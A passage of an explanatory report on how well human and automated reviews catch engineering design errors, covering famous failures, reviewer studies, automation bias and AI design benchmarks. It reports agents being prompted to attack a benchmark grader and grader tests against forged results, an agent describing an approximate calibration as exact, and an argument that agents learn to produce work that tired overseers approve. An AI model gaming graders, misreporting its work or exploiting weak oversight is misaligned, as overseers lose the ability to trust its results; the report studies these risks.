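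Random testing was a poor way to find this error, but a complete check of the table would have been easy. A computer could quickly have compared all 2,048 entries with the mathematical limits on what each may contain. Whether such a check would have worked depends on what went wrong, and accounts differ. Intel said that a script left out a few entries when it loaded the table into the circuit. If so, engineers could have caught the mistake by comparing the circuit with the original table. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) disputes this because the chip is missing 16 entries, 11 of them harmlessly, in a pattern that fits a mathematical mistake about where the limit lies. In that case the original table was also wrong, and a check that used the same mistaken limit would have approved it. To catch the error, someone would have had to derive the limit again independently.

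A third account, from the architect of a later Intel processor, is that engineers shrank the table shortly before release and testers trusted a faulty proof that this was safe. The microscope study gives good reasons to doubt this, including that the table still had unused rows, which the engineers could have removed if they had needed the space. Trusting a faulty proof is still a real risk, and a machine-checked proof would reduce it, but only if the theorem stated the right limit.

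The bug also shows how hard it is to estimate the cost of an error that reaches customers. Intel calculated that a typical user would encounter it once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold a competing processor, suggested that it could affect customers every few days. The two companies agreed about the circuit but made different assumptions about how people use computers. Edelman (1997), who analysed the mathematics of the bug, thought that evaluating the risk to users might well be infeasible. Nicely seems to have been the only person who noticed the error in actual use, so lost confidence accounted for nearly all of the 475 million dollar cost.

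### Ariane 5: the right part for another rocket

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. Nobody was hurt, but the explosion destroyed the rocket and its research satellites, a loss usually estimated at several hundred million dollars. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what happened almost instruction by instruction.

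Ariane 5's inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement, used practically the same software as Ariane 4's, where it had worked well. One part of the software lined up the instruments before launch. It had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because of an Ariane 4 requirement about interrupted countdowns. During that time it converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, and the number exceeded that limit.

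The computer was designed to shut down after any such error. Its backup ran identical software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Engineers had considered this kind of error. They found seven variables that could cause it, protected four, and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that these three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true of the horizontal speed on Ariane 4. Several project partners agreed to the decision. The reasons did not appear in the program code, and the Board found that the volume of documents had effectively hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

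The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the inertial system, so even thorough tests against that specification could not expose the problem. A simulation of the whole flight with the real unit could have exposed it, and the project originally planned one. In 1992 the project decided to use a software model instead, partly because the real unit was considered fully qualified. The Board accepted the technical arguments for this decision but thought it risky to assume that use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit for a new rocket. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) treats the accident as a case in system engineering, which fits because the software behaved as specified.

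Ariane 5 appears to have had more review than any of the other three projects. All the major partners took part, along with outside experts, and the Board credited the reviewers with dealing with "literally thousands of problems". It still called the review process a contributory factor, because the reviewers had not fully analysed the limits of the software or realised that the tests could not reveal them. The Board recommended that reviewers examine the substance of an argument instead of confirming that someone has done a verification, and that specifications and tests include trajectory data. In *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA accepted all the recommendations and promised to use real equipment in system tests wherever possible.

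An AI agent that assembles a design from proven parts could easily repeat this mistake, because a part's clean test record would not include the conditions that were never tested.

### How far to trust famous failures

People led all four projects, so the failures don't show whether AI designs are better or worse. They do show that a human sign-off is weak evidence that a person reviewed the design. At the Hyatt, the connection went into the building effectively unreviewed, even though the drawings had been stamped. If an automated process had skipped the human step there, the only loss would have been a person to hold responsible.

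People reviewed the work at Sleipner and on Ariane 5, and another review of the same kind would probably have missed the errors too. The reviewers needed new information, either from a rough calculation made independently of the computer model (Sleipner) or from a test using the new rocket's trajectory (Ariane 5). Software could do both today, but someone would still have to decide to make a rough estimate for a wall that nobody had flagged, or to retest a unit with a perfect record. The need for that decision is the strongest argument these cases offer for keeping an engineer involved, although the engineers on these projects did not make it.

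Famous failures are also a badly biased sample of design reviews, because an inquiry begins only after a review has missed an error. Fifty serious errors escape if engineers make 1,000 and reviewers catch 95% of them, but also if engineers make 100 and reviewers catch half. The inquiries would look much the same in both cases, although review is far more effective in the first. The Ariane Board's report mentions the thousands of problems that reviewers dealt with in only half a sentence, and there would have been no report if the flight had succeeded.

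How well known a design error becomes also depends on more than its severity. Intel's 1995 list of known errors in the Pentium had 21 entries, but few people could name any besides the division bug. One Pentium engineer suggested that this bug caused such an outcry because customers could easily reproduce it on their own computers. An error that appears only at certain temperatures, or that a company settles privately, is less likely to become a case study. Hindsight also makes errors look easier to catch than they were. The missing calculation looks obvious once investigators know which wall broke, but the designers had several thousand places to consider.

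The cases are therefore good evidence of how errors get past reviewers, but poor evidence of how often this happens. Estimating the share of errors that reviewers catch (h in the cost model) requires experiments in which someone knows beforehand how many errors the design contains.

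## How well human reviewers catch design errors

Measuring h, the share of remaining errors that a reviewer catches, requires knowing what the errors are, so experimenters usually plant them. Structural engineers were already doing this in the 1980s.

### Checking structural calculations

Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, studied three kinds of check. In self-checking, designers go over their own work. In independent detailed checking, a second engineer works through the design. In overview checking, a second engineer judges the result without doing checking calculations. The self-checking data came from engineering students' exam answers, and the rest from surveys of practising engineers.

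In one survey, described in *Human Error in Structural Reliability IV*, Stewart and Melchers gave engineers a set of wind load calculations for a low frame, with several errors planted in it. They compared detection with the size of each error, its effect on the design and the time the checker spent, and found existing models of checking too simple. Their own models include the size of the error, the time spent and the checker's experience, so a single value of h is a simplification.

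In *Decision Model for Overview Checking of Engineering Designs*, engineers judged whether a structural design was undersized, correct or oversized. The more experienced engineers were no better at recognising a safe design, though they were better at picking an economical one.

Stewart (1992), in *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design*, shows which errors a plausibility check can find. He simulated a designer who sizes a concrete beam in 11 steps, with error rates taken mostly from tests on students and engineers. The designer redoes earlier steps when a result looks unreasonable. These are the average numbers of errors per 1,000 designs:

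| Type of step | Before self-correction | After | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 205 | 27 | 87% |
| Reading a value off a chart | 18 | 2 | 88% |
| Reading a value from a table | 50 | 35 | 30% |
| Choosing steel bars from a table | 12 | 12 | 1% |
| All steps | 285 | 76 | 73% |

The simulation assumes that a beam depth looks reasonable if it is within 50% of the correct depth. A slipped decimal point usually puts the depth outside that limit, but a number from the wrong row of a table often doesn't. Stewart calls such limits highly subjective, but real reviewers probably also catch the first kind of error more often than the second. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to review AI designs by looking them over, because software seldom slips a decimal point. A design may instead use an office live load for a floor that ends up full of archives, which is wrong but looks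 reasonable.

The same kind of model can estimate what a superior's check adds. De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, simulated the design of a concrete beam in an office building. The share of error-free designs was 78% without any check, 85% after self-checking and 89% after a superior's check, so the superior corrected only about a quarter of the remaining faulty designs. Yet the superior's check cut the calculated probability of failure by a factor of roughly three to five, because the errors it removed were mostly large ones that left too little steel in the beam. De Haan and colleagues warn that the absolute probabilities mean little, since the underlying error rates are subjective. The comparison still suggests that h is higher for dangerous errors than for errors in general, provided that the dangerous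 ones look odd to an experienced reviewer.

Two related models estimate how much checking is enough. *Error Control in Member Design* simulates the design of a steel rafter, and in it two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures caused by human error. In *Optimization of Structural Design Checking*, the best strategy for such a rafter was a thorough self-check plus an overview check. A full independent check was worth its cost only where failure would be catastrophic, which agrees with the cost formula's emphasis on L. Two checkers who each find 75% of errors would together miss about 6% if they worked independently, but neither would find a wrong load that both trusted.

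*State of Internal Design Review Process in Structural Engineering* (2023), based on interviews with 22 people at 16 US firms, found that about 70% of firms had a formal internal review and that building designers typically spent only 5% of a project's hours on it. Structure magazine's *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (2014) summarises interviews with 35 structural engineers about how errors were found. In 23 of 87 cases, someone found the error by comparing two approaches to the same problem. Fourteen errors were found only in the field.

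### Reading a design and testing it

The most detailed detection rates come from railway signalling. Shryane (2003), in *Human Error in the Design of a Safety-Critical System*, studied Solid State Interlocking, a British system in which a computer program decides which routes and signals are safe to set. Engineers write the data for each stretch of track. Others check the data by reading the code, and testers operate a simulated layout to see whether it allows anything dangerous.

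Shryane built a simplified version of both tasks and planted 16 faults in two track layouts. The participants were students with about 90 minutes of training. They worked at their own pace and did not know how many faults there were. In the first experiment 12 of them read the code and 14 tested the behaviour. A second experiment had 12 in each group. The table shows how often they found three kinds of fault:

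| Planted fault | Readers, first experiment | Testers, first experiment | Readers, second experiment | Testers, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant track section in the conditions for a green signal | 92% | 42% | 75% | 25% |
| Conflicting routes allowed, points in different positions | 69% | 100% | 50% | 48% |
| Conflicting routes allowed, points in the same position | 84% | 90% | 29% | 52% |

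A reader can see immediately that a track section doesn't belong in a rule, while a tester can find out only by switching every section on the layout to "occupied" and watching the signal. Conflicting routes are easier for a tester to catch, by trying to set both at once, than for a reader, who has to work out the position of the points and translate it into the system's labels.

If people miss faults independently, two testers in the first experiment would both miss the irrelevant track section 34% of the time, while a tester and a reader would both miss it only 5% of the time. Groß found the same benefit from combining a fuzzer with a language model. However, Shryane's groups were small, and in the logs of real projects testers did better than readers on signal faults, the reverse of the laboratory result. The evidence is therefore stronger that testing and reading miss different faults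 than it is about which faults each misses.

Overall, readers found 84% of the faults in the first experiment and 59% in the second. The faults were the same and the procedure nearly so, but the experiments differed mainly in their participants, who studied engineering or computer science in the first and a wider range of sciences in the second. Both figures are far above the h of 0.3 in the worked example for the chip, but h refers to errors that automatic checks have already missed. Shryane's faults had not been filtered beforehand, and each participant had 16 of them to find. If 1% of finished designs were faulty, a reviewer would see 99 sound ones for each faulty one, and their attention would very likely suffer.

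There is much less evidence on engineers who review AI-made designs. In *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026), a physicist worked with an AI system to design a particle detector for a proposed collider. The physicist caught a factor-of-two mistake, a circular argument about monitoring one instrument, and technology that didn't suit its purpose. Later editing turned up inconsistent numbers and unsupported claims that the physicist had missed during the work. This is a single case, and nobody knows how many errors remained, so it gives no detection rate, but it does suggest that one expert's review is not enough.

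### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. It announced events and recommended actions. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about two thirds of the time, even though fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

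The same researchers then tested remedies. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. This gives some support to the licensing boards' view that a personal stake makes an engineer more careful, although the engineers in the Hyatt case had a great deal at stake and still did no calculation. Training about automation bias led people to follow fewer wrong recommendations, but it did not help them notice events the aid had missed. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone.

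The result on missed events is the more worrying one for design review, because a clean report from a simulator or a design-rule check works much like an automated aid that gives no alert. The report doesn't cover conditions that nobody programmed the tool to examine, and the reviewer is there to find the errors that arise in those conditions.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two, and it fell furthest short in tasks that required a decision. Adding the AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding people made the result worse when the AI was better.

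The cost formula assumes that a reviewer never introduces an error into a good design. Suppose 1% of designs are faulty and the reviewer fixes half of those. If the reviewer also introduced an error into one good design in 200, the new errors would cancel almost all of the benefit. Rerunning the automatic checks after every change catches most of these new errors. If the checks catch 98% of them, the reviewer would have to damage about a quarter of the good designs to cancel the benefit.

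The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled ended in mid-2023, before AI agents could complete designs, so they are now mostly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do. Teams today also have the option of a second AI reviewer. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper. Shryane's students, by contrast, found missing code at least as easily as wrong code. This may be because they had a sheet of signalling rules to work from, since reviewers must know what should be there to notice that it is missing. Litvak did not count false alarms, and psychology papers are very different from circuits.

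### What happened when output doubled

Agents also change how much there is to review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code), and they did so in ten months.

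The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and most of the extra reviewing consisted of approvals without comments.

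The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This may be partly because the lost human reviews had not been catching much, but AI review grew at the same time and could equally have taken over the work. He and colleagues interpret the result only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because reverts miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

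Other data suggest that the company is not unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 42% of developers said the pressure to review faster had grown and 13% said it had eased.

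### From software to hardware

Reverting a software change is usually cheap. If one change in 50 has to be undone, at 200 dollars each time, the average cost is four dollars per change, which pays for less than two minutes of an engineer's time. It is therefore reasonable for a software company to let most changes through and watch for problems in use. With a 30-million-dollar mask set, the same 2% error rate would cost an average of 600,000 dollars per tape-out. A building frame cannot be reverted, and a defect in it may stay hidden until a heavy snowfall ten years later.

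However, the software result carries over to most of the hardware design process. Until tape-out, a chip is a set of files, and an agent can undo a change to the circuit description as easily as a change to a website. The same is true of a steel frame until the owner releases it for construction. Having a person approve each intermediate change adds little here, provided the checks run again on the final version. The findings of He and colleagues do not cover the release itself. Some products can still be partly corrected after delivery, because firmware can work around certain circuit errors.

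### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, and a user who has to approve step after step soon stops paying close attention. Because the agent does the work, the user also gets less practice at it and becomes worse at recognising mistakes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because a better machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare occasions when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, the agents learn to produce work that is easy to approve.

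Mitchell and colleagues respond to several objections. They doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts and needs someone to follow a plan as it unfolds. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but doubt these would solve the problem, because people rarely study explanations closely and an explanation can itself create unjustified trust.

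Their paper is a position paper with no new experiment. It mostly cites studies of chatbots, essay writing and programming, and some of the evidence is self-reported. Its argument applies best to an engineer on the loop, who watches an agent run. An engineer who signs off a frozen design has an easier task, since the drawings don't change during the review. The loss of skill is a more serious threat to engineering. The contractor on Sleipner A could design the replacement base by hand because its engineers still knew how. An engineer who has only approved an agent's frames may be unable to estimate the forces even roughly.

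### When a check finds errors and when it only adds a name

The simplest reply to Mitchell and colleagues is to ask for fewer approvals. Their own remedies include setting limits within which an agent may act freely and requiring explicit verification before a consequential step. Macedo, who advises placing the person at the irreversible step, calls a human checkpoint "supervision, not automated verification", and found that only one of 50 published agent workflows relied mainly on such a checkpoint. If an engineer has 40 hours for a project in which the agent makes 200 changes, they can spend 12 minutes on each change or all 40 hours on the release. If they review only the release, a misread requirement may survive until the end, when correcting it means redoing most of the work. A fast agent makes that much quicker than it used to be, but a short review of the requirement at the start would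 avoid it.

The reviewer also needs to check the design against an outside source. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI model reviewed short financial briefs that gave three figures for each of three companies, and could look up a limited number of those figures in the original filings. It caught none of the planted errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. An experienced engineer would catch some errors by reading alone, because an engineer knows roughly what a beam should weigh. But if a wrong number is plausible, only a comparison with an outside source will expose it. For a structure, that means recalculating the main forces from the owner's description of the building, not from the loads in the agent's own report.

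People tend to agree with an answer they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. A structural reviewer could read the owner's brief and write down the loads and approximate beam sizes before opening the drawings. A chip reviewer could list the cases the circuit must handle before reading the list of cases the agent tested. This takes longer, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence suggesting that users dislike systems that make them think first. Nobody seems to have measured how many more design errors this method would catch, so the case for it rests on the research on anchoring.

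A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in the designs it sends them. Mitchell and colleagues propose treating missed errors as a signal that a reviewer needs a break or retraining. A reliable estimate requires a fairly large number of planted errors, since a reviewer who finds 10 of 20 could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The company also has to make sure it removes every planted error before manufacture.

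The forms that engineers sign don't show which kind of review took place. On the *Calculation model design and check certificate* from the UK's Institution of Structural Engineers, the checker confirms, among other things, that the data are accurate and complete and that the results are "consistent with inputs and expectations". The signed certificate looks the same whether the checker worked out those expectations beforehand or only glanced at a tidy report.

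Human review catches additional errors when the reviewer has enough time and brings something the design process lacked, such as a conversation with the owner, a separate calculation or a different method of testing. It helps most with errors in the requirements, which automatic checks can't detect. If the reviewer only reads what the agent wrote and confirms that the automatic checks passed, the review probably catches almost none of the errors that matter, and the signature just settles who is responsible for them.

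## How AI agents score on engineering design tests

The value of a review also depends on how often a design is wrong before review, which is p in the cost formula. Benchmarks are the best available measure of p. They give several AI systems the same tasks and grade the results with software. In engineering, the software usually simulates the finished design, so a persuasive report does not raise the agent's score.

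### Valid designs and designs that work

*PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 combinations of a language model and the agent program that runs it. Its 26 tasks involve photonic chips, which guide light, and more than half also involve heat and electric current. In the 16 design tasks, the agent gets a specification and a starter design and works out the rest. In the 10 reimplementation tasks, it gets a published paper about a device and has to rebuild it and match its performance.

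One design task asks for a chip that sorts light of four wavelengths into four outputs, using microscopic rings tuned by electric heaters. The grader first checks that the layout obeys the factory's design rules, that each heater has its own wiring, that every ring stays within five degrees of 300 kelvin, and that the heaters and their wiring use no more than 200 milliwatts. It then compares the simulated performance with targets, such as each output receiving at least half of its own light and no more than about 1.6% of another channel's. A submission passes if it meets all the requirements of the first check and reaches at least 95% of every target.

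The validity checks cover different kinds of fault. A four-port optical switch has 51 checks. One submission for it obeyed all the design rules, but the connection check found that two heaters each touched three separate metal nets.

Each agent has two hours and 40 probes. A probe is a trial submission that returns errors and performance figures the agent can use to revise its design. Agents can't read or change the grader, which runs in a separate container. It accepts only the design files, rebuilds the device from them and recomputes every figure instead of relying on the agent's reported results. Momeni and colleagues tested the grader on forged results and short-circuited heaters, and it rejected them. They also ran two tasks whose instructions encouraged the agent to attack the grader. The agents declined or stopped, but Momeni and colleagues consider this too small a test to show that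 the grader would withstand a determined attack.

The table gives the results for five of the 11 combinations:

| Model | Valid designs (of 16) | Designs that passed (of 16) | Reimplementations that passed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 16 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 11 | 2 | 2 |
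| GLM 5.3 Flash, maximum effort (Z.ai) | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Three models tie for the best pass rate, at five of 26 tasks (19.2%). The models vary widely in how many valid designs they produce, but very little in how many of those designs work. Every reimplementation was valid, but no model passed more than three.

Passing is all or nothing, so Momeni and colleagues also score how good each design is. Every task has a quantity J for the agent to minimise, which combines shortfalls in performance with costs such as chip area. The score is

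S = 1 / (1 + J/c)

where c is a reference value. For a reimplementation task, c is the J of the published device. A design that equals the reference scores 0.5, and an invalid design scores 0. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.474 over all the tasks. On the design tasks it scored at least 0.5 on nine and at least 0.75 on only three, so a good many of its failures were reasonable designs that missed one or more targets.

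Part of the explanation may be that a validity check identifies a specific fault, which an agent can repair. Astra's probes found such faults 148 times on the design tasks, and Astra still finished with 16 valid designs. But when a test finds that too much light leaks between channels, the result doesn't show which of dozens of dimensions to change.

### How to read a 19% pass rate

The pass rate may understate what the agents can do. Experts built a reference design for each design task, but it only had to be valid, so nobody has shown that all the performance targets can be met. The comparison also includes no human engineers, and an expert with two hours and 40 probes might fail many of these tasks too.

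The agents had two hours per task, which is very little time to design a chip. On an average task, Astra used nearly all of it, along with about 25 probes and $37 of model use. Only GLM 5.3 Flash, one of the weakest models, had a second run with a larger budget. With four hours and 60 probes, it produced valid designs on six of the 16 tasks, up from three, and its mean design score rose from 0.098 to 0.150. On a simple waveguide bend, it used 60 probes instead of 5 and got a worse result. This suggests that more time alone doesn't make a weak model perform well, but it is poor evidence about what Astra could do in a week.

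Scores on individual tasks vary widely, and most models had one run per task. Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.13 on the four-wavelength chip with one agent program and 0.80 with another. Averages vary less. Over three complete runs, Sonnet's overall mean was 0.316, with a standard deviation of 0.011.

To find out what went wrong, Momeni and colleagues had another language model examine 89 of the agents' working logs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon calibrated heaters in isolation and described the result as exact, although the grader simulates how 30 heated zones affect one another. GLM 5.3 Flash found a sign error and calculated the corrected values, but kept using the old ones. An engineer following the work could have caught both mistakes. Many other failures contained no such mistake to catch. In 21 of the 24 reimplementation logs where the device did not beat the published one, the agent worked sensibly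 and made no mistake other than breaching the instructions.

These failed benchmark tasks are not escaped errors, because the grader reported all of them and a team with the same grader would not build the chip. The risk comes from an agent that keeps retrying against a grader that accepts some wrong designs, like the checker in the earlier example, which accepts 2% of wrong attempts. Astra missed the targets on seven out of eight design tasks. If it were wrong that often on each attempt and resubmitted until that checker accepted a design, about 12% of the accepted designs would be wrong. That is far more than the 1% in the worked example for the cost formula, and a careful reviewer would be correspondingly more valuable.

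### Circuit boards, machines and offshore lines

*HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026) turns 300 circuit board projects from open-source sites into design tasks and supplies the data sheets for the parts. The language model divides the board into modules, assigns parts to them, connects the pins within each module and joins the modules into one schematic. The grader checks the connections against fixed rules, such as a requirement that two chips that communicate use matching pins. It then runs the circuit in LTspice, a standard circuit simulator, and checks that voltages and currents at chosen points stay within set limits.

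On average the six models passed 72% of the connection checks and 59% of the simulations, but only 4.4% to 8.15% of their boards were fully correct. This gap is unsurprising because every part of a board has to be right. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model, passed 78% of the connection checks. At that rate, a model would pass ten independent checks on a board only 8% of the time. Typical errors were giving one microcontroller pin two functions and leaving out some of a chip's parallel ground connections, both of which a rule check can find.

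The figures for boards are probably out of date, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are much older than the models in the photonics test. The grader may also have rejected some boards that would have worked, which would make the figures too low. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit has many correct designs and that they could not write rules for all of them.

A grader can avoid this problem by testing only how the design behaves. *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets 101 tasks in Simulink, a program in which engineers draw a machine and its controls as a block diagram and then simulate it. The tasks come from ten fields, including batteries, robotics and aircraft. One task is to model a tiltrotor aircraft that hovers, tips its rotors forward and flies on its wings. The grader simulates the model in six scenarios, one of which combines a payload with wind.

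Before grading, a Simulink model file must exist, run, and contain the required functions, correctly connected. The grader then scores it from 0 to 100 on up to six qualities, such as accuracy, robustness across operating conditions and recovery from disturbances. The total is a weighted geometric mean of these scores, so a zero on any one makes the total zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 42.86. Its file existed in about 95% of cases, ran in 86%, and had the required functions correctly connected in 77%. The experts' reference models averaged 96.01.

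Zhang and colleagues also checked the grading software by having two engineers rate 30 of the models without seeing its scores. The engineers' average ranking agreed with the software's (a correlation of 0.94) about as closely as the two engineers agreed with each other (0.87).

The results suggest that looking at a design is not a reliable way to review it. Experts sorted 95 of Opus's diagrams by how closely they resembled the reference. Of the 39 that resembled it closely, seven scored zero, so a reviewer who approved diagrams because they looked familiar would have let some of the worst models through. Among the models that passed all three gates, those with a quite different structure averaged 61 and the close matches averaged 60. High-scoring models could also be hard to review. Experts judged eight of the 31 models that scored 70 or more to be severely disordered, with problems such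 as overlapping blocks and lines that were difficult to trace.

In both of these benchmarks, the model could work in steps. *OceanCoder* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2026) allows only one attempt at each of its 665 tasks, and the model can't run its program before submitting it. Each task asks for a program that models offshore equipment, such as a mooring line, a pipeline or a load being lowered to the seabed, in the simulation software OrcaFlex. The grader checks that the program built the specified system, completed the analysis and reported the right quantities within a set tolerance. Of ChatGPT-6 Sol's programs, 27.5% ran and 7.82% were correct.

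Xue and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 12,000 checked examples and used the grader's verdicts to train it further. Before the training it solved none of the tasks. Afterwards it solved 51.43%, but the average hides very different results:

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Solved by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar problem with new numbers | 352 | 89% |
| Changed structure, such as a line with one softer segment | 237 | 11% |
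| Cases adapted from real projects and industry examples | 76 | 3.5% |

The training had mostly taught the model to put new numbers into familiar procedures. A company that saw only the model's results on routine jobs might stop reviewing its work, and the next unusual job would then go unreviewed. The comparison with ChatGPT-6 Sol is uneven because that model had no special training in OrcaFlex. The 7.82% reflects its first attempt, and an agent that could run OrcaFlex would probably do better.

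The offshore tasks also show that a simulation can run to the end and still be wrong. Xue and colleagues inspected 100 generated programs by hand. Seventy ran to the end, but 22 of those (31%) were wrong: sixteen had modelled the wrong system and six had reported the wrong result. In one lowering task, a program modelled the lines holding a 65-tonne load as 55 millimetres thick instead of 70 and overestimated the peak force on the seabed by 37%. Another calculated a force of 607 kilonewtons correctly but reported it with the wrong sign. The complete grader agreed with the manual inspection in all 100 cases.

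### What a checker inside the loop adds

An agent does much better if it can test its own work. Zhang and colleagues picked ten Simulink tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 already did well, one from each field, and repeated them with simulation switched off, though the agent could still build and compile its models. Its score fell from 78.46 to 7.88, and the share of models that passed the third gate fell from 100% to 13%. Choosing tasks the agent had done well probably exaggerates the drop a little, but it can't explain one this large.

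*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* tests a structural design system with five AI agents on 44 beams, trusses and frames. A single prompt, one agent with all the tools, and the five agents in sequence each met the building code in 56.8% of runs, so adding agents made no difference. In another version, software lists every violation after each analysis, with its size and which way to change the design, for example that a beam bends 21% too far and needs a deeper section. The language model must then revise the design, up to ten times. With this loop, 98.6% of runs met the code, and the designs used about 6% less material. Switching to another language model made no detectable difference in a small test on five cases.

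About six of the 440 runs with the loop still produced designs that violated the code, all of them frames. The loop can enlarge a beam or column but can't rearrange the frame, as these designs required. The system marked them as failed and listed the remaining violations, so an engineer overseeing it would know which designs to review.

The checker that guided the repairs also did the final scoring, so the 98.6% is weaker evidence of compliance than it appears. If one of the checker's code rules were wrong, the loop would push every design towards the same mistake and then count it as compliant. The researchers tested the analysis engine against ten standard cases with known answers, which is good evidence that the calculated forces are correct but not that the code rules are.

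The loop also reduced the designs' spare strength. The lowest safety factor in each design averaged about 10.4 without the loop and 6.7 with it, because the loop trims material that the stated loads don't require. That is good engineering if the stated loads are right, but a trimmed beam has less spare strength if the real load is higher, as when an office floor is used to store archives.

Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, used a second AI agent as the checker. A constitutive model predicts how a material, such as rubber or skin, responds to load, and engineers build it into their simulations. It must satisfy nine physical conditions. One is that stretching a material and returning it to its original shape can't create energy. In the study, one agent writes the model, and an inspector agent reads the code and sends it back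 if a condition seems to be broken. Numerical tests over a large sample of deformations then show whether the approved models really comply. The table gives the share that did not:

| Set-up | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No inspector | 10% | 53% |
| Inspector reads the code | 5% | 40% |
| Inspector may also run the numerical tests | 7% | 17% |

Each figure is based on about 120 models, so the drop from 10% to 5% is roughly six models and could be chance. Kimi's improvement with the numerical tests is too large to be chance, so the weaker AI gained most from a real test. When its inspector only read the code, 40% of the models the inspector approved were still faulty.

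Tacke and colleagues told the inspector to run a test only if it was unsure, because they wanted to measure its own judgment. Opus was sometimes sure of a wrong answer. It also raised many false alarms when it had no tests. The researchers examined some of the models it rejected and found that 97% of them complied with all nine conditions. An engineering team has no reason to let the agent decide when to test and can run every test on every model.

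These errors are especially troublesome because the material model becomes part of the simulator that automatically checks the next design. The same fault in a rubber model could cause a bridge bearing to pass its simulation and then fail in use.

### What the tests leave out

People carefully prepared the requirements in all of these benchmarks. Qiu and colleagues rewrote the board descriptions by hand to remove ambiguities, and Zhang and colleagues compared each Simulink specification with a working reference system. This preparation is fair to the agents, but it removes the errors that automatic checks are worst at finding. Even a pass on the photonics tasks only verifies that the design meets its requirements, since an expert had already decided what the device should do.

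The structural researchers tested their system on 33 requests that were vague, contradictory, incomplete or irrelevant, or in which the user cancelled or left the choices to the system. It mishandled three. After they corrected the causes, it handled all 33 correctly, but they had used those same requests to find the faults, so the perfect score doesn't show how the system would handle new ones.

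All the graders work in simulation. Some photonics tasks repeat the simulation for up to 12 manufacturing variations, but Momeni and colleagues warn that a design that passes may still be hard to make or may behave differently in the laboratory. The circuit board test ends with the schematic, before anyone has placed a part or routed a wire.

The graders test only the conditions someone listed. The Simulink benchmark has 595 scenarios, about six per task. The six for the tiltrotor include wind and a payload at its limit, but not a rotor failure. The structural checker applies static limits to flat, linear-elastic structures, so it doesn't cover earthquakes or fatigue. Xue and colleagues note that their grader checks a program against a specified numerical problem and doesn't show that the prediction would hold at sea.

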